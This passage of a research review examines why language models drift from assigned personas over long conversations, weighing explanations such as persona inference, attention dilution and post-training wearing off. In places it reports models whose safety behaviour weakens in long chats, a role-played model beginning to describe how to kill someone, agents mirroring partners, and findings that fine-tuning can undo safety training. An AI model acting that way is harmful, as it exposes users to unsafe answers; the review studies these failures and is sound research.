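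Meta presents an example in which the treated model keeps following the instruction over multiple turns. This fits the training-length account well, since the original data did little to teach the model that an instruction still applies several turns later. But an attention map also showed that the treated model attended strongly to the instruction for more of the dialogue than the untreated model did, which fits the attention-dilution account. The two explanations are compatible, because training can teach a model where to direct its attention.

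Li and colleagues later found that LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation with another chatbot. If the released model was trained with Ghost Attention, as Meta's report suggests, then training on examples of instructions that apply throughout a conversation was not enough to prevent drift. The examples may have been too few or too short, or the other chatbot's messages may have pulled the model away from its role regardless of what its training had covered.

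### OpenAI's statement about long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

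"Degrade" is imprecise here, because a conversation does not change the model's weights. Behavior that training produced in short exchanges became less dependable in long ones. The training-length account predicts this, but OpenAI did not say that short training conversations were the cause. The user's wording also changes over many messages and the model's earlier concessions accumulate, either of which could contribute. OpenAI's statement concerns safety behavior, which is only part of a persona.

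Reliability in long conversations can apparently improve. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. OpenAI did not say how long these conversations were, or whether it had used longer ones in training. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced more safety updates for risks that emerge over time.

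### Does drift appear where training is thin?

If this account is right, models trained on long conversations should drift less. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a base model on complete long chats and another copy on the same replies cut into separate exchanges. If the first copy kept its persona at round 40 and the second did not, the missing earlier turns would be the likely cause. The comparison of cut conversations by Graf and colleagues comes close to this design, but there seems to be no published version that measures persona.

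*Point of Order* (2025) offers indirect evidence from simulated public meetings in which models played particular speakers. It measured how well the simulated remarks could be matched to the right speaker early and late in a meeting. On one dataset, the score fell over the meeting by 0.302 and 0.353 for two models that were only prompted. After fine-tuning, their scores rose over the meeting by 0.160 and 0.109. The proposed reason for the rise is that a simulated meeting becomes more like the training material as it accumulates history and exchanges between speakers. This applies the training-length account in reverse, with the persona getting stronger as the rounds become more familiar. However, fine-tuning also taught the models how these speakers talk, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

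*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains models across several turns and checks consistency as late as round 60, but it too changes both the length of the training conversations and what the training rewards.

The account less easily explains why Lu and colleagues saw drift in therapy-like conversations but little in coding. If a lack of multi-turn training were responsible, coding should have had more of it than personal advice. In both open datasets, coding has less. In Tulu, 4.3% of coding examples are multi-turn, compared with 7.6% of advice examples, and in SmolTalk the figures are 46.4% and 91.7%.

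Lu and colleagues did not test models trained on those sets, but they did test Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In the preference data for the original Llama 3, coding dialogues were also shorter than general English ones, averaging 3.2 turns against 4.1. They contained more text, though, at 1,621 tokens per example against 1,000, so the account could still hold if length is measured in tokens and Meta used similar data for Llama 3.3. Some of the writing conversations are also hard to reconcile with the account, which would lead us to expect later rounds to be less stable. These conversations began further from the Assistant and moved back toward it as they went on.

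A defender of this explanation can reply that the newest models have trained on plenty of long material, but of the wrong kind. Developers now want models to work through coding tasks with many steps and tool outputs, and presumably train them on such tasks. That would prepare a model for a long debugging session but not for weeks of talk about someone's loneliness. This is plausible because Bai and colleagues found that training on long inputs helped most on tasks that resembled the training. They compared their own varied examples with 12,000 examples from another dataset, whose long material came only from books and academic papers. Training on the other dataset gave slightly better results on questions about a single document, but a score of only 4.46, compared with 6.21, on a broader range of long requests.

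The reply doesn't easily explain why Ding and colleagues found drift in long coding sessions, where agentic training should help most. Defenders could point out that the probes asked about preferences and experience, and that training probably contains few such questions after hours of coding. But this weakens the claim about length, because such questions might be just as rare in the first round. If rare subjects are enough to cause drift, the training-length account becomes a claim about content.

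The account also doesn't predict which character should appear once a conversation goes beyond what training covered well. A model playing HAL 9000 may return to the default Assistant because post-training teaches the default thoroughly and long role-play hardly at all. The small number of role-play conversations in Tulu supports this explanation. But when a model drifts away from the default Assistant, something else has to explain which character replaces it.

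## Does the base model's behavior return?

The base model is the obvious place to look for whatever replaces the assistant persona, because it could already write as many characters. But the base-model explanation covers three claims, and each predicts a different endpoint for a drifting assistant.

### Three claims under one name

| Claim | Where a drifting model should end up |
|---|---|
| Text continuation: the model goes back to extending a document instead of answering as one speaker | Wherever the text so far points, with more slips such as writing the user's next message |
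| Resurfacing characters: the model still writes as one speaker, but a character from pre-training replaces the Assistant | A coherent character that suits the conversation, and a different one in another conversation |
| Wearing off: post-training is a thin change whose effect fades as the conversation grows | The base model's behavior whatever the topic, with fewer refusals and less trained politeness |

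Text continuation would be hard to spot in an ordinary chat. After forty polite answers, the most likely next piece of text is another polite answer, so a pure text predictor would mostly go on sounding like the Assistant. It might do so even without the earlier answers. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 on MT-Bench, a set of two-round conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. With no worked examples, and with software that always picked the top-ranked word and discouraged repetition, the base model scored 6.61 on the opening questions, compared with 8.06 for its post-trained version.

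Some evidence also suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own turns. In the coin-flip test described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the Assistant's preferred task even while writing the user's message. This is one test of one model, but if post-training changes even the user's side of a transcript, a long conversation alone seems unlikely to turn the model back into a neutral text predictor.

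### An assistant with gaps in its character

The claim that other characters resurface draws heavily on *the void*, nostalgebraist's 2025 essay, which describes the Assistant as an underspecified character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* summarizes the essay as arguing that post-training never defined the Assistant coherently, and that patterns from descriptions of many different assistant behaviors fill the gaps.

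For example, post-training may determine how the Assistant explains a sorting algorithm but have little effect on what it says it would miss if someone switched it off. A model answering the second question can draw on much fiction about machines that long for things. This would explain why Lu and colleagues saw drift in discussions of AI's nature but little when the model helped with code.

However, the gaps exist from the first message, so they can't explain why a model would change character in round 20. The claim about resurfacing characters must still be combined with persona inference or self-conditioning to explain that change.

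The hypothesis that drift is a return to the base model's behavior is hard to refute, since pre-training text contains almost any character that a drifting assistant might resemble. A stricter version would specify the character in advance. For example, if a certain kind of conversation leads the assistant to speak as a machine that yearns, the base model should also write that character when given the same conversation, and do so more often than it writes other characters.

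### What further training brings back

Much of the support for the claim that post-training wears off comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model again. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that post-trained models tend to return to their pre-training behavior when trained further, and called this elasticity. They compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the less stiff spring further, and stiffness represents the amount of training data behind a behavior.

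They derive the comparison from data compression, since a model that predicts a text well could also store it in few bits. For a small amount of new training data, their theorem comes to this, up to a constant factor:

loss of fit to post-training data ≈ (size of pre-training data / size of post-training data) × loss of fit to pre-training data

If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger than the post-training data, new training damages the model's fit to the post-training data roughly 1,000 times faster than its fit to the pre-training data. The proof uses an idealized model that learns all the data jointly, whereas real post-training comes after pre-training. It also assumes that the data follows a particular heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues consider the theory's main limitation.

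Their experiments tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a model should be easier to train back toward its starting point than further away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved every model at three stages. They then trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones, and later versions on the replies of earlier ones. Training backward gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The loss may also have been lower simply because an earlier version's replies are easier to predict.

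The second prediction, rebound, is that a more thoroughly post-trained model should return to the base model's behavior faster. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but a small number of unsafe examples made them less safe than models that had seen fewer. Their safety fell quickly at first, then more slowly. The same happened when positive and negative film reviews replaced the safe and unsafe replies. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

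The new examples in the rebound test taught the opposite behavior, so some decline was inevitable. In a follow-up, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used harmless examples instead. They fine-tuned two post-trained models on 3,000 ordinary instructions and answers, chosen by how strongly each example would change the weights. They then measured how far each fine-tuned model's predictions diverged from those of its base model and of its original post-trained version. A divergence of zero means the predictions are identical.

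| Model and examples used | Divergence from base model | Divergence from post-trained model | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, strongest effect on weights | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, moderate effect | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strongest effect on weights | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, moderate effect | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Before this training, harmful requests succeeded 2.1% of the time with Qwen and 3.2% with Llama. The examples with the strongest effect left both models closer to their base models than the moderate examples did, as elasticity predicts. But the return was only partial, and Llama remained much closer to its post-trained version than to its base. The examples with the strongest effect were also mostly short-answer tasks, whereas post-trained models tend to give long answers, so part of the return may have been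 a return to shorter answers.

All of these experiments changed the weights. Because a conversation leaves the weights unchanged, it cannot weaken post-training in the sense that elasticity describes. Bigelow and colleagues' equation likewise treats the prior set by training as a constant. Applying elasticity to drift would require showing that reading a long conversation affects a model in the same way as further training, which the experiments by Ji and colleagues and Bach and colleagues did not address.

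### Where trained and base models choose different words

A separate line of research supports the weaker claim that post-training is a thin change. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes the method, which compares a post-trained model with its base model one token at a time. The post-trained model first generates a reply to a question. At each position in the reply, researchers give the base model the question and the reply so far, then check how highly it ranks the post-trained model's next token. The position is unshifted if the base model ranks that token first, marginal if it ranks it second or third, and shifted if it ranks it lower.

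*Nudging* (2024) applied nearly the same test to versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo, and found that disagreement was concentrated where the base model was uncertain. The base model gave its most likely token a probability below one half at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions with strong disagreement. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), an earlier comparison found that the differences were almost entirely in discourse markers, polite phrases and safety disclaimers, while the words that carried the content stayed the same.

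*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that most of what post-training adds is concentrated at the start of a reply and is largely a matter of style. In one of its examples, starting the reply with "To find" was enough to turn a base model's blunt answer into an orderly, step-by-step one.

These findings are often cited as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that post-training mainly teaches it how to present them. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) adds that a base model, given worked examples and hints about content, can produce responses that are as similar to a post-trained model's responses as the post-trained model's responses are to one another. Reasoning may be an exception, as *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* argues.

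### Why agreement on later words proves little

The token comparisons have a built-in bias, because the base model always continues a reply that the post-trained model began. By the twentieth word, the text shows that a polite and orderly assistant is speaking. A base model would then predict similar words just by continuing the text, even if it would rarely have started the reply that way.

Suppose, for illustration, that a base model assigns a 5% probability to an assistant of this kind before the reply starts, and that each token of the reply is 1.5 times as probable from that assistant as from any other writer. That probability rises to 75% after ten tokens and over 99% after twenty. The two models' predictions would then differ mainly at the beginning of the reply, however large the difference in their starting preferences. Similarly, the poems in Marklová and colleagues' study may have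 made the prompts redundant.

Agreement on later words therefore doesn't show that post-training stops having an effect after the first line. To find out, researchers would have to give both models a partial reply that has already gone wrong to continue. If the post-trained model moves back toward the Assistant and the base model continues the mistake, post-training must still affect the later words.

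A thin change from post-training isn't necessarily temporary. Every reply in a conversation has its own first words, and the model writes them with the same weights in round 40 as in round 1. Only the conversation history is different. If post-training mostly affects how a reply opens, it could make self-conditioning easier, because earlier replies can set a different pattern for openings and the rest of a reply tends to follow from its start.

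The same bias affects what looks like the most direct test of whether post-training wears off: measuring the divergence between a post-trained model and its base throughout a long conversation. The divergence should fall to zero if post-training wears off, but it could also shrink because the base model imitates the Assistant's style in the transcript. A fall toward zero would therefore be ambiguous, though a divergence that stayed well above zero would be good evidence that post-training had not worn off.

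### Training lasts into the second round better than examples do

If post-training only made an existing style more likely, a few good examples in the context should have about the same effect as training. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a method called URIAL, which places a set of rules and three model answers before the user's question. These are some of their MT-Bench scores for the first and second question of a conversation:

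| Model | Base model with three examples: first, second | Post-trained version: first, second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61, 6.61 | 7.37, 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71, 5.09 | 8.96, 8.51 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99, 5.55 | 8.06, 7.21 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96, 5.04 | 8.96, 9.03 |

On first questions, the base models came fairly close to their post-trained versions, and Llama-2-70B did slightly better than its post-trained version. On second questions they fell well behind, especially GPT-4's base model. One reason is that all three examples were single exchanges. With the examples extended to two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's score on second questions rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

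A fairer comparison used the same kind of single-exchange examples either in the context or for fine-tuning. As the number of examples grew, scores on second questions rose with fine-tuning but fell when the examples were in the context, eventually below the base model's score with no examples. When fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, Mistral almost matched its official post-trained version on second questions, although it had trained only on first ones.

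So what the models learned from fine-tuning carried over to a new situation better than what they learned from imitating examples. This counts against the idea that post-training is too shallow to last beyond the exchanges it covered, and somewhat against the training-length account. But the test covers only two rounds and measures answer quality. Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the models kept a particular character, let alone for a hundred rounds.

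### Fading roles move toward the default Assistant

The three claims differ most clearly on where drift ends, and the best evidence comes from Luz de Araujo and colleagues. They ran interviews and task-based dialogues with each of the eight characters, and with no assigned role as a baseline. They then repeated each dialogue with the questions in a different order, for a total of 36 dialogues per model. GPT-4o wrote the interview questions, such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The tasks came from real users and included a shortbread recipe and a trip to Lyon.

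The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the model separate test questions after each cut. This let them compare a model playing a character, such as Gaston, the conceited hunter, with the same model with no assigned character at the same point in the conversation. In the task-based dialogues, the model's portrayal of its characters had weakened measurably by about round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, the decline became clear only in the last rounds.

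The researchers looked for what replaced the characters, using software that finds sets of words typical of one group of texts but not another. At the start, "Magnificent" was typical of Gemini 2.5 Flash as Gaston, while "As", "an" and "AI" together were typical of the model with no role. As the dialogues went on, the characters' word patterns became rarer and those of the model with no role became more common. When the researchers repeated the search on the final answers, they found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished answers with a role from answers without one. More than half of the differences remained, so the models had moved toward their default without fully returning to it.

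Their answers to harmful requests changed in the same way. At first, models with a role were more willing to help than models without one. When a user asked how to kill someone painfully, Gemma 3 as the vampire Lestat began by describing where to strike. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused outright in the same role. Across the study, refusals of harmful requests by models with a role rose toward the level of models without one.

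This is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training wears off. The model with no role is still post-trained, and its refusals and its habit of calling itself an AI come largely from that training. If post-training had faded over 100 rounds, refusals should have become rarer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing context dilutes the role description until it can no longer override the model's "strong pretrained priors", but their data indicate a return to the default that post-training created. Paul's case ended similarly, with an agent that said it was Claude.

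Some results fit less well with a simple return to the default. At the start, models with a role refused harmless requests more often than models without one, and in interviews their refusals increased as the dialogue went on. Gemma 3, playing the witch Mary Sibley, helped stage a massacre for a TV show at the start but refused by round 102. A few late refusals were also in character. When a user asked for Minnie Mouse's address, Gemini, playing the teenager Juno MacGuff, replied that she was not a Disney character's personal assistant.

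The study included no base models, so it can't show how much the late replies differed from a base model's. A base model might also write "As an AI" now and then, since recent pre-training text probably contains many chatbot transcripts. Someone defending the wearing-off explanation could add that even the models with no role became worse at following instructions late in the task-based dialogues. But the effect of model size doesn't fit elasticity, because rebound was stronger in larger models, whereas larger models in this study kept to their roles better.

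Persona inference and attention dilution both predict a move toward the default Assistant, and neither requires the base model to return.

### Conversations between models end in different places

Conversations between two copies of a model, with no person to steer them back, give some evidence of where a model goes when it leaves the default Assistant, which assigned roles can't show. In 2025 Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4 repeatedly entered what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes more than 90% of these conversations as moving from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, as the vocabulary shrank to very little.

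One proposed explanation is that each copy of Claude responds to the other's warmth with slightly more warmth, so a small bias grows with every turn. The bliss would then be an exaggeration of the trained Assistant. But the final exchange of symbols looks little like anything post-training would reward, and pre-training text includes plenty of mystical writing. The conversation could therefore show a character from pre-training resurfacing, or the model amplifying a trained trait by conditioning on its own output. Starting Claude's base model from the middle of such a conversation would show whether post-training is needed to reach the same ending.

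*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* looked for similar endpoints in ordinary debates. Two copies of a model argued for and against one of 20 controversial claims over 20 turns. A separate program turned every reply into a list of 384 numbers that reflect its content and style, and the researchers subtracted each topic's average. The replies of different models started out close together and then moved apart, each model's toward its own region. This also happened when the models had no side to argue, and a sample of repeated runs ended in similar places.

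The main score for how separate these regions are is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's final replies. All the models scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, but the score can't fall below 1 even if the groups overlap completely, because the average squared distance between two groups includes the spread of the first. The repeated runs and the models' different habits are better evidence that the regions are separate.

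Those habits were easy to recognize. Another language model rated the replies from 0 to 1 on several traits. Claude Haiku scored 0.331 for commenting on the conversation itself, far above the next highest model, Qwen 3.5, at 0.116. Nemotron agreed most of the time (0.837), and Grok 4.1 seldom did (0.123).

The models became more different from one another in long conversations. If such conversations simply removed post-training, we might expect the models to become more alike, since developers pre-train on much of the same public text. This argument is limited because base models also differ from one another and the study did not test any. A model's region might reflect its pre-training data, its post-training or both. The debates involved content as well as character, so a model could also reach its own region by favoring certain arguments.

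When two different models debated, the partner affected where each model ended up. Their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the endpoints each had reached with a copy of itself. The results ranged from 68% closer for two small GPT models to slightly further apart for Grok and Gemini Flash. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. Claude's partners began to comment on the conversation more often, much as the chatbots in Li and colleagues' study took up instructions that only their partners had received.

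None of the three claims about the base model predicts this transfer by itself. The claim about wearing off doesn't include any effect of the partner. A return to text continuation would explain copying but not Claude Haiku's resistance. The claim about resurfacing characters would require pre-training to supply a character with each partner's habits, and would also need to explain why some models adopt that character more readily than others.

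## How can an experiment tell the explanations apart?

In a debate between two models, each model's character could change because of its partner's messages, its own earlier replies or the growing length of the transcript. All three are present at once, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. Conversations between a person and an assistant have the same problem.

Several changes happen together over an ordinary chat, and statistical adjustment can't separate all of them. If each round adds about 300 tokens, then after 40 rounds the system prompt is 12,000 tokens back and the context holds 40 user messages and 40 replies. The subject has probably changed, and the user may have become friendlier or more irritated. The distance from the system prompt nearly equals the length of the conversation, so there are no long chats with a nearby prompt to compare. The user's tone is partly a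 response to the model's replies, so adjusting for tone would also remove some of the replies' effect.

Very long chats are also rare. Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that their dialogues of over 100 rounds are longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats with language models. People who talk to an assistant for that long may want company or role-play more than help with a task, so comparing long chats with short ones partly means comparing different people.

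An experiment can change one part of the context and keep the rest the same. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) keeps the question the same and varies whether the preceding reply showed a behavior such as refusal or sycophancy. The model tends to repeat the behavior. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) describes 200 sessions that crossed three factors: whether the model played a therapy client or an ordinary interviewee, whether the interviewer was warm or reserved, and whether the questions came in one conversation or each in a new one. This design can show, for example, whether warmth matters more when the history remains visible. But starting a new conversation removes the user's messages, the model's replies and the accumulated length together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

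*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) compares telling a model to ignore its history with deleting that history. A user presses for a particular answer to a factual question over three turns. In some conditions the model is then told to disregard the pressure, which stays in the context, and in another the pressure is removed. The same comparison would be useful for personas. If deletion restored a persona but the instruction did not, the old text would still be influencing the replies despite the instruction.

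### Explanations that answer different questions

Several of these explanations can be true together because they describe different things. Persona inference describes what the model computes, which is how likely each character is given the text. Attention dilution describes how the network might compute it. The training-length and base-model accounts mainly explain why training left the model with these tendencies. Self-conditioning identifies the model's own replies as the influential text. It competes with persona inference only in the version where the model copies patterns without inferring a character.

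A single equation can hold most of these ideas. For a model that a system prompt has told to play a vampire:

log odds of the vampire = *b* + *s* × *I* + *E*

Here *b* is the prior from training, *I* is the evidence from the instruction at the start, *s* is the fraction of the instruction's influence that remains, and *E* is the total evidence from later exchanges. In strict persona inference, *s* is always 1. Under dilution, *s* falls as text accumulates. Short training examples could explain why *s* falls at unfamiliar lengths or why the prior for a vampire persona that lasts through a long conversation is so low. Under self-conditioning, most of *E* comes from the model's own replies.

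Suppose *b* is −6 and *I* is 10, so the vampire starts with log odds of 4, or a probability of 98%. If 40 practical exchanges each subtract 0.05, the probability falls to 88%. If the instruction instead loses 30% of its influence and the exchanges supply no evidence, it falls to 73%. If both happen, it falls to 27%, and the default Assistant becomes the more likely speaker. Neither evidence nor dilution was enough to cause that change by itself, so it would make little sense to ask which one did.

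Dilution could be how a network carries out persona inference. As attention moves from the instruction to recent practical answers, the instruction has less influence and the answers have more, roughly as persona inference requires. Dilution and exact inference differ when the new text is meaningless, because filler takes attention from the instruction but provides no evidence about the persona. Adding filler therefore tests how closely the network approximates exact inference.

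### What each explanation predicts

The table gives each explanation in its simplest form. The predictions are about an assigned persona, except in the column without a system prompt, where they are about the default Assistant. The base-model row covers only the claim that post-training wears off, because the claim that characters from pre-training resurface relies on persona inference or self-conditioning to select the character. A dagger (†) marks a prediction shared with at least one other row in the same column.

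| Explanation | Meaningless filler | On-persona replies substituted | System prompt repeated near the end | No system prompt | Training on long conversations | Where drift ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona inference | No drift† | Less drift† | Less drift† | Drift possible† | Depends on the examples† | The character that best fits the conversation |
| Self-conditioning | No drift† | Less drift† | Little effect† | Drift possible† | Depends on the examples† | More of whatever the first slips were like |
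| Attention dilution | Drift† | Little effect† | Less drift† | No drift | Depends on the examples† | The default Assistant |
| Short training | Drift† | Little effect† | Less drift† | Drift possible† | Less drift | No prediction |
| Base model (wearing off) | Drift† | Little effect† | Little effect† | Drift possible† | Little effect | The base model's behavior |

No column separates all five explanations. If filler caused no drift, that would count against dilution, short training and wearing off, but it would not help to choose between persona inference and self-conditioning. Those two both predict less drift when on-persona replies replace the original ones. If self-conditioning were the only cause, replacing the replies should eliminate the drift whatever the user had written, whereas persona inference predicts that some drift would remain as long as the user's messages suit another character.

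Several predictions in the table depend on details. If training lacked examples with poor earlier replies, rather than long conversations, the short-training account also predicts that substituted replies will help. Training on long conversations could help under persona inference if the examples show the Assistant staying in character with a hostile user, under self-conditioning if they show recovery from a slip, and under dilution if they teach the model to keep attending to its instructions. A reduction in drift after such training therefore wouldn't confirm the short-training account. A stronger test would be the one suggested earlier, which compares training on complete long chats with training on the same replies cut into separate exchanges.

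The filler test can also miss dilution, because a strong instruction can lose much of its influence before the replies change. A more sensitive test would vary the length of the filler and follow it with the same three sarcastic user messages each time. If dilution has weakened the persona, those messages should be more likely to make the assistant drop it after longer filler. Under strict persona inference, the length of the filler should make no difference.

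Repeating the system prompt needs a control too, because any new message might interrupt the pattern of the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that had made a mistake. They compared a note giving the correct value with an empty note matched for role, position, number of turns and length in tokens. The correct note raised the agents' success on the remaining steps from 51% to 66%. Fifteen of the papers they had read discussed this kind of control, and all fifteen reported lacking it. For a persona, the equivalent would be an irrelevant reminder matched in the same ways. Another condition could move the system prompt to the end instead of repeating it, which would change its position without adding instructions.

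### Dividing a gap between two causes

Suppose a judge scores how well an answer fits the persona, from 0 (lost) to 3 (fully kept). These scores are invented:

- After meaningless filler, the average is 2.9.
- After a real conversation of the same length, it is 2.2.
- After the same conversation with the model's replies rewritten to fit the persona, it is 2.6.

The content of the real conversation lowers the score by 0.7, and rewriting the replies recovers 0.4 of this, or 57%. This does not necessarily mean that self-conditioning caused 57% of the drift and the user's messages caused the rest.

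That conclusion needs a fourth condition, in which the drifted replies appear among neutral user messages. Suppose it scores 2.8, and let the filler score stand in for a neutral conversation with on-persona replies:

| | Neutral user messages | Real user messages |
|---|---|---|
| On-persona replies | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Drifted replies | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The drifted replies lower the score by 0.4 among the user's real messages but by only 0.1 among neutral ones. As a share of the 0.7 gap, that is 57% or 14%, depending on the comparison. Statisticians call the difference between the two effects an interaction:

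interaction = (2.6 − 2.2) − (2.9 − 2.8) = 0.3

This 0.3 appears only when the drifted replies and the real messages occur together, so neither accounts for it alone. A researcher with only the first three scores could not detect it.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. If every on-persona answer scores 3 and every other answer scores 0, dividing the average score by three gives the probability that the persona is speaking. The first three scores correspond to log odds of 3.37, 1.01 and 1.87. In log odds, rewriting recovers 0.86 of a gap of 2.36, or 37%, compared with 57% of the gap in scores. If the evidence from the replies and the evidence from the user's messages add up in log odds, as persona inference assumes, the missing score should be about 2.77 on the original scale. Two causes that do not interact in log odds can therefore produce a large interaction in the scores.

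Pakhomov and colleagues found an interaction too strong for a change of scale to remove. They stopped AI agents just after a step that changed a database. They then showed another model a receipt reporting that the step had succeeded or failed, and separately controlled whether the change was in the database. When the change was missing, the success receipt lowered the task completion rate from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, it raised the rate from 38% to 49%. Averaged over both situations, the receipt seems to have little effect, because the average hides a drop in one and a rise in the other. Similarly, a cheerful reply in an assistant's history might steady the persona in one conversation and look out of place in another.

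### What a rewritten reply changes

Rewriting the earlier replies removes evidence against the persona and adds evidence for it. In the worked example, some of the recovered 0.4 could come from the new replies acting as reminders, so that figure may overstate the harm the old replies did. A condition with neutral replies would help separate the two effects. If replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" raised the score from 2.2 to 2.4, removing the drifted replies would account for 0.2 and adding on-persona ones for the other 0.2. Li, Li and colleagues used this replacement in their study of task performance, but point out that a long run of identical text is an unusual pattern. A model might respond to the repetition as well as to the missing replies.

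Edits often change several things at once. In one experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues gave agents the same correct value, presented either as a note from the user or as the agent's own completed action. The note helped and the completed action did harm, but the two also differed in their apparent author, their position, whether the original mistake stayed visible and whether they were true. Similarly, a rewritten persona reply could be longer, clearer or more confident than the original. Researchers could check for this by also rewriting the drifted replies without changing their persona, to see whether rewriting alone affects the score.

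Keeping the user's messages fixed also leaves out any drift that replies cause through the user's reactions, a limitation Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge in their own design. The 0.4 could therefore understate the total effect of self-conditioning, even though it might overstate the direct effect.

An experimenter could keep the conversation coherent by swapping only the assistant replies that the user never addressed. This may often be possible, since Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of user turns in multi-turn conversations were self-contained. But the experiment would then leave out the exchanges in which users respond most directly to what the assistant said.

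### Who plays the user

Experimenters often let a second model play the user, which makes long conversations easy to produce. Luz de Araujo and colleagues criticize earlier drift studies for this because it mixes the effect of conversation length with the effect of two models interacting. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) found in *Echoing* that agents abandoned their roles and mirrored their partners in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and setting. They argue that tests of a single agent would not predict this failure, since a human user normally steers the conversation.

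Conversations between two copies of one model are especially hard to interpret. The copies have the same habits, so each one's messages resemble the other's earlier replies, and an experiment meant to measure the user's influence may instead measure self-conditioning. The way the software assembles the conversation history can also matter. *SPASM* (2026) reports frequent echoing when a program simply joined the speakers' messages into one history, and none when it assembled the history differently. Some apparent drift may therefore come from a model losing track of which turns are its own.

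A simulated user may drift too. A model told to play an impatient customer may return to its polite default, and the tested model would then be responding to a polite customer by round 30. Scripted messages avoid this problem. Graf and colleagues generated each of their messages independently, partly to avoid conversational drift and the cost of simulating a user live. But a scripted user doesn't react to the model, so the experiment leaves out any drift that depends on the two influencing each other.

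### Histories that another model wrote

Giving every tested model the same transcript may make the comparison unfair, because most of the models must continue replies they did not write. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five post-trained models read one another's answers to the same 20 questions. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible words and low when it is confident. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This difference almost disappeared in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, so post-training seems to have created it. It was also close to zero in post-trained models with about 2 billion parameters, so experiments on small models may miss the problem.

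Llama's entropy was also lower when it read text written in the same persona it was playing, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. A conversation history in another model's style could therefore make the next reply less predictable, even if the persona were the same throughout. That might look like drift, or make a slip out of the persona more likely. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models sometimes recognize planted replies as foreign, or return to their usual answer without mentioning the planted replies.

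The safest approach is to have the tested model write both versions of its history. It could write the on-persona replies with the system prompt placed just before each message, and the drifted replies during a normal long conversation. Researchers could then test each model on the pair of histories it wrote. Comparing models would be harder, because each would have different text in its context.

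### When judges disagree

Most studies use a language model as a judge to score the persona, and its scores may not match those of a person or another model. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared 250 of their judge's ratings with one researcher's and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Judges can also disagree about whether drift occurred. When Ding and colleagues scored their collection of coding sessions with five families of judges, the average drift ranged from 0.17 points to −0.12, where a negative number means that the persona became stronger.

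Small samples can create false disagreements between judges. With five answers per condition, Ding and colleagues first found drift of 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with one judge and −0.20 with another. With 125 answers per condition, the results were 0.90 and 0.82. They attribute the earlier difference to chance and to some GPT-5 judgments being cut off by a length limit.

Two judges can also agree on the amount of drift while their scores support different explanations. Suppose a second judge gives the same 2.9 after filler and 2.2 after the real conversation, but gives the rewritten version 2.8 instead of 2.6, perhaps because it gives less weight to tone. Rewriting would then recover 86% of the gap instead of 57%. Automatic counts of words or phrases typical of a persona don't depend on a judge's taste, but they miss changes in attitude expressed in ordinary words.

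## Is drift caused by the length of a conversation or by its content?

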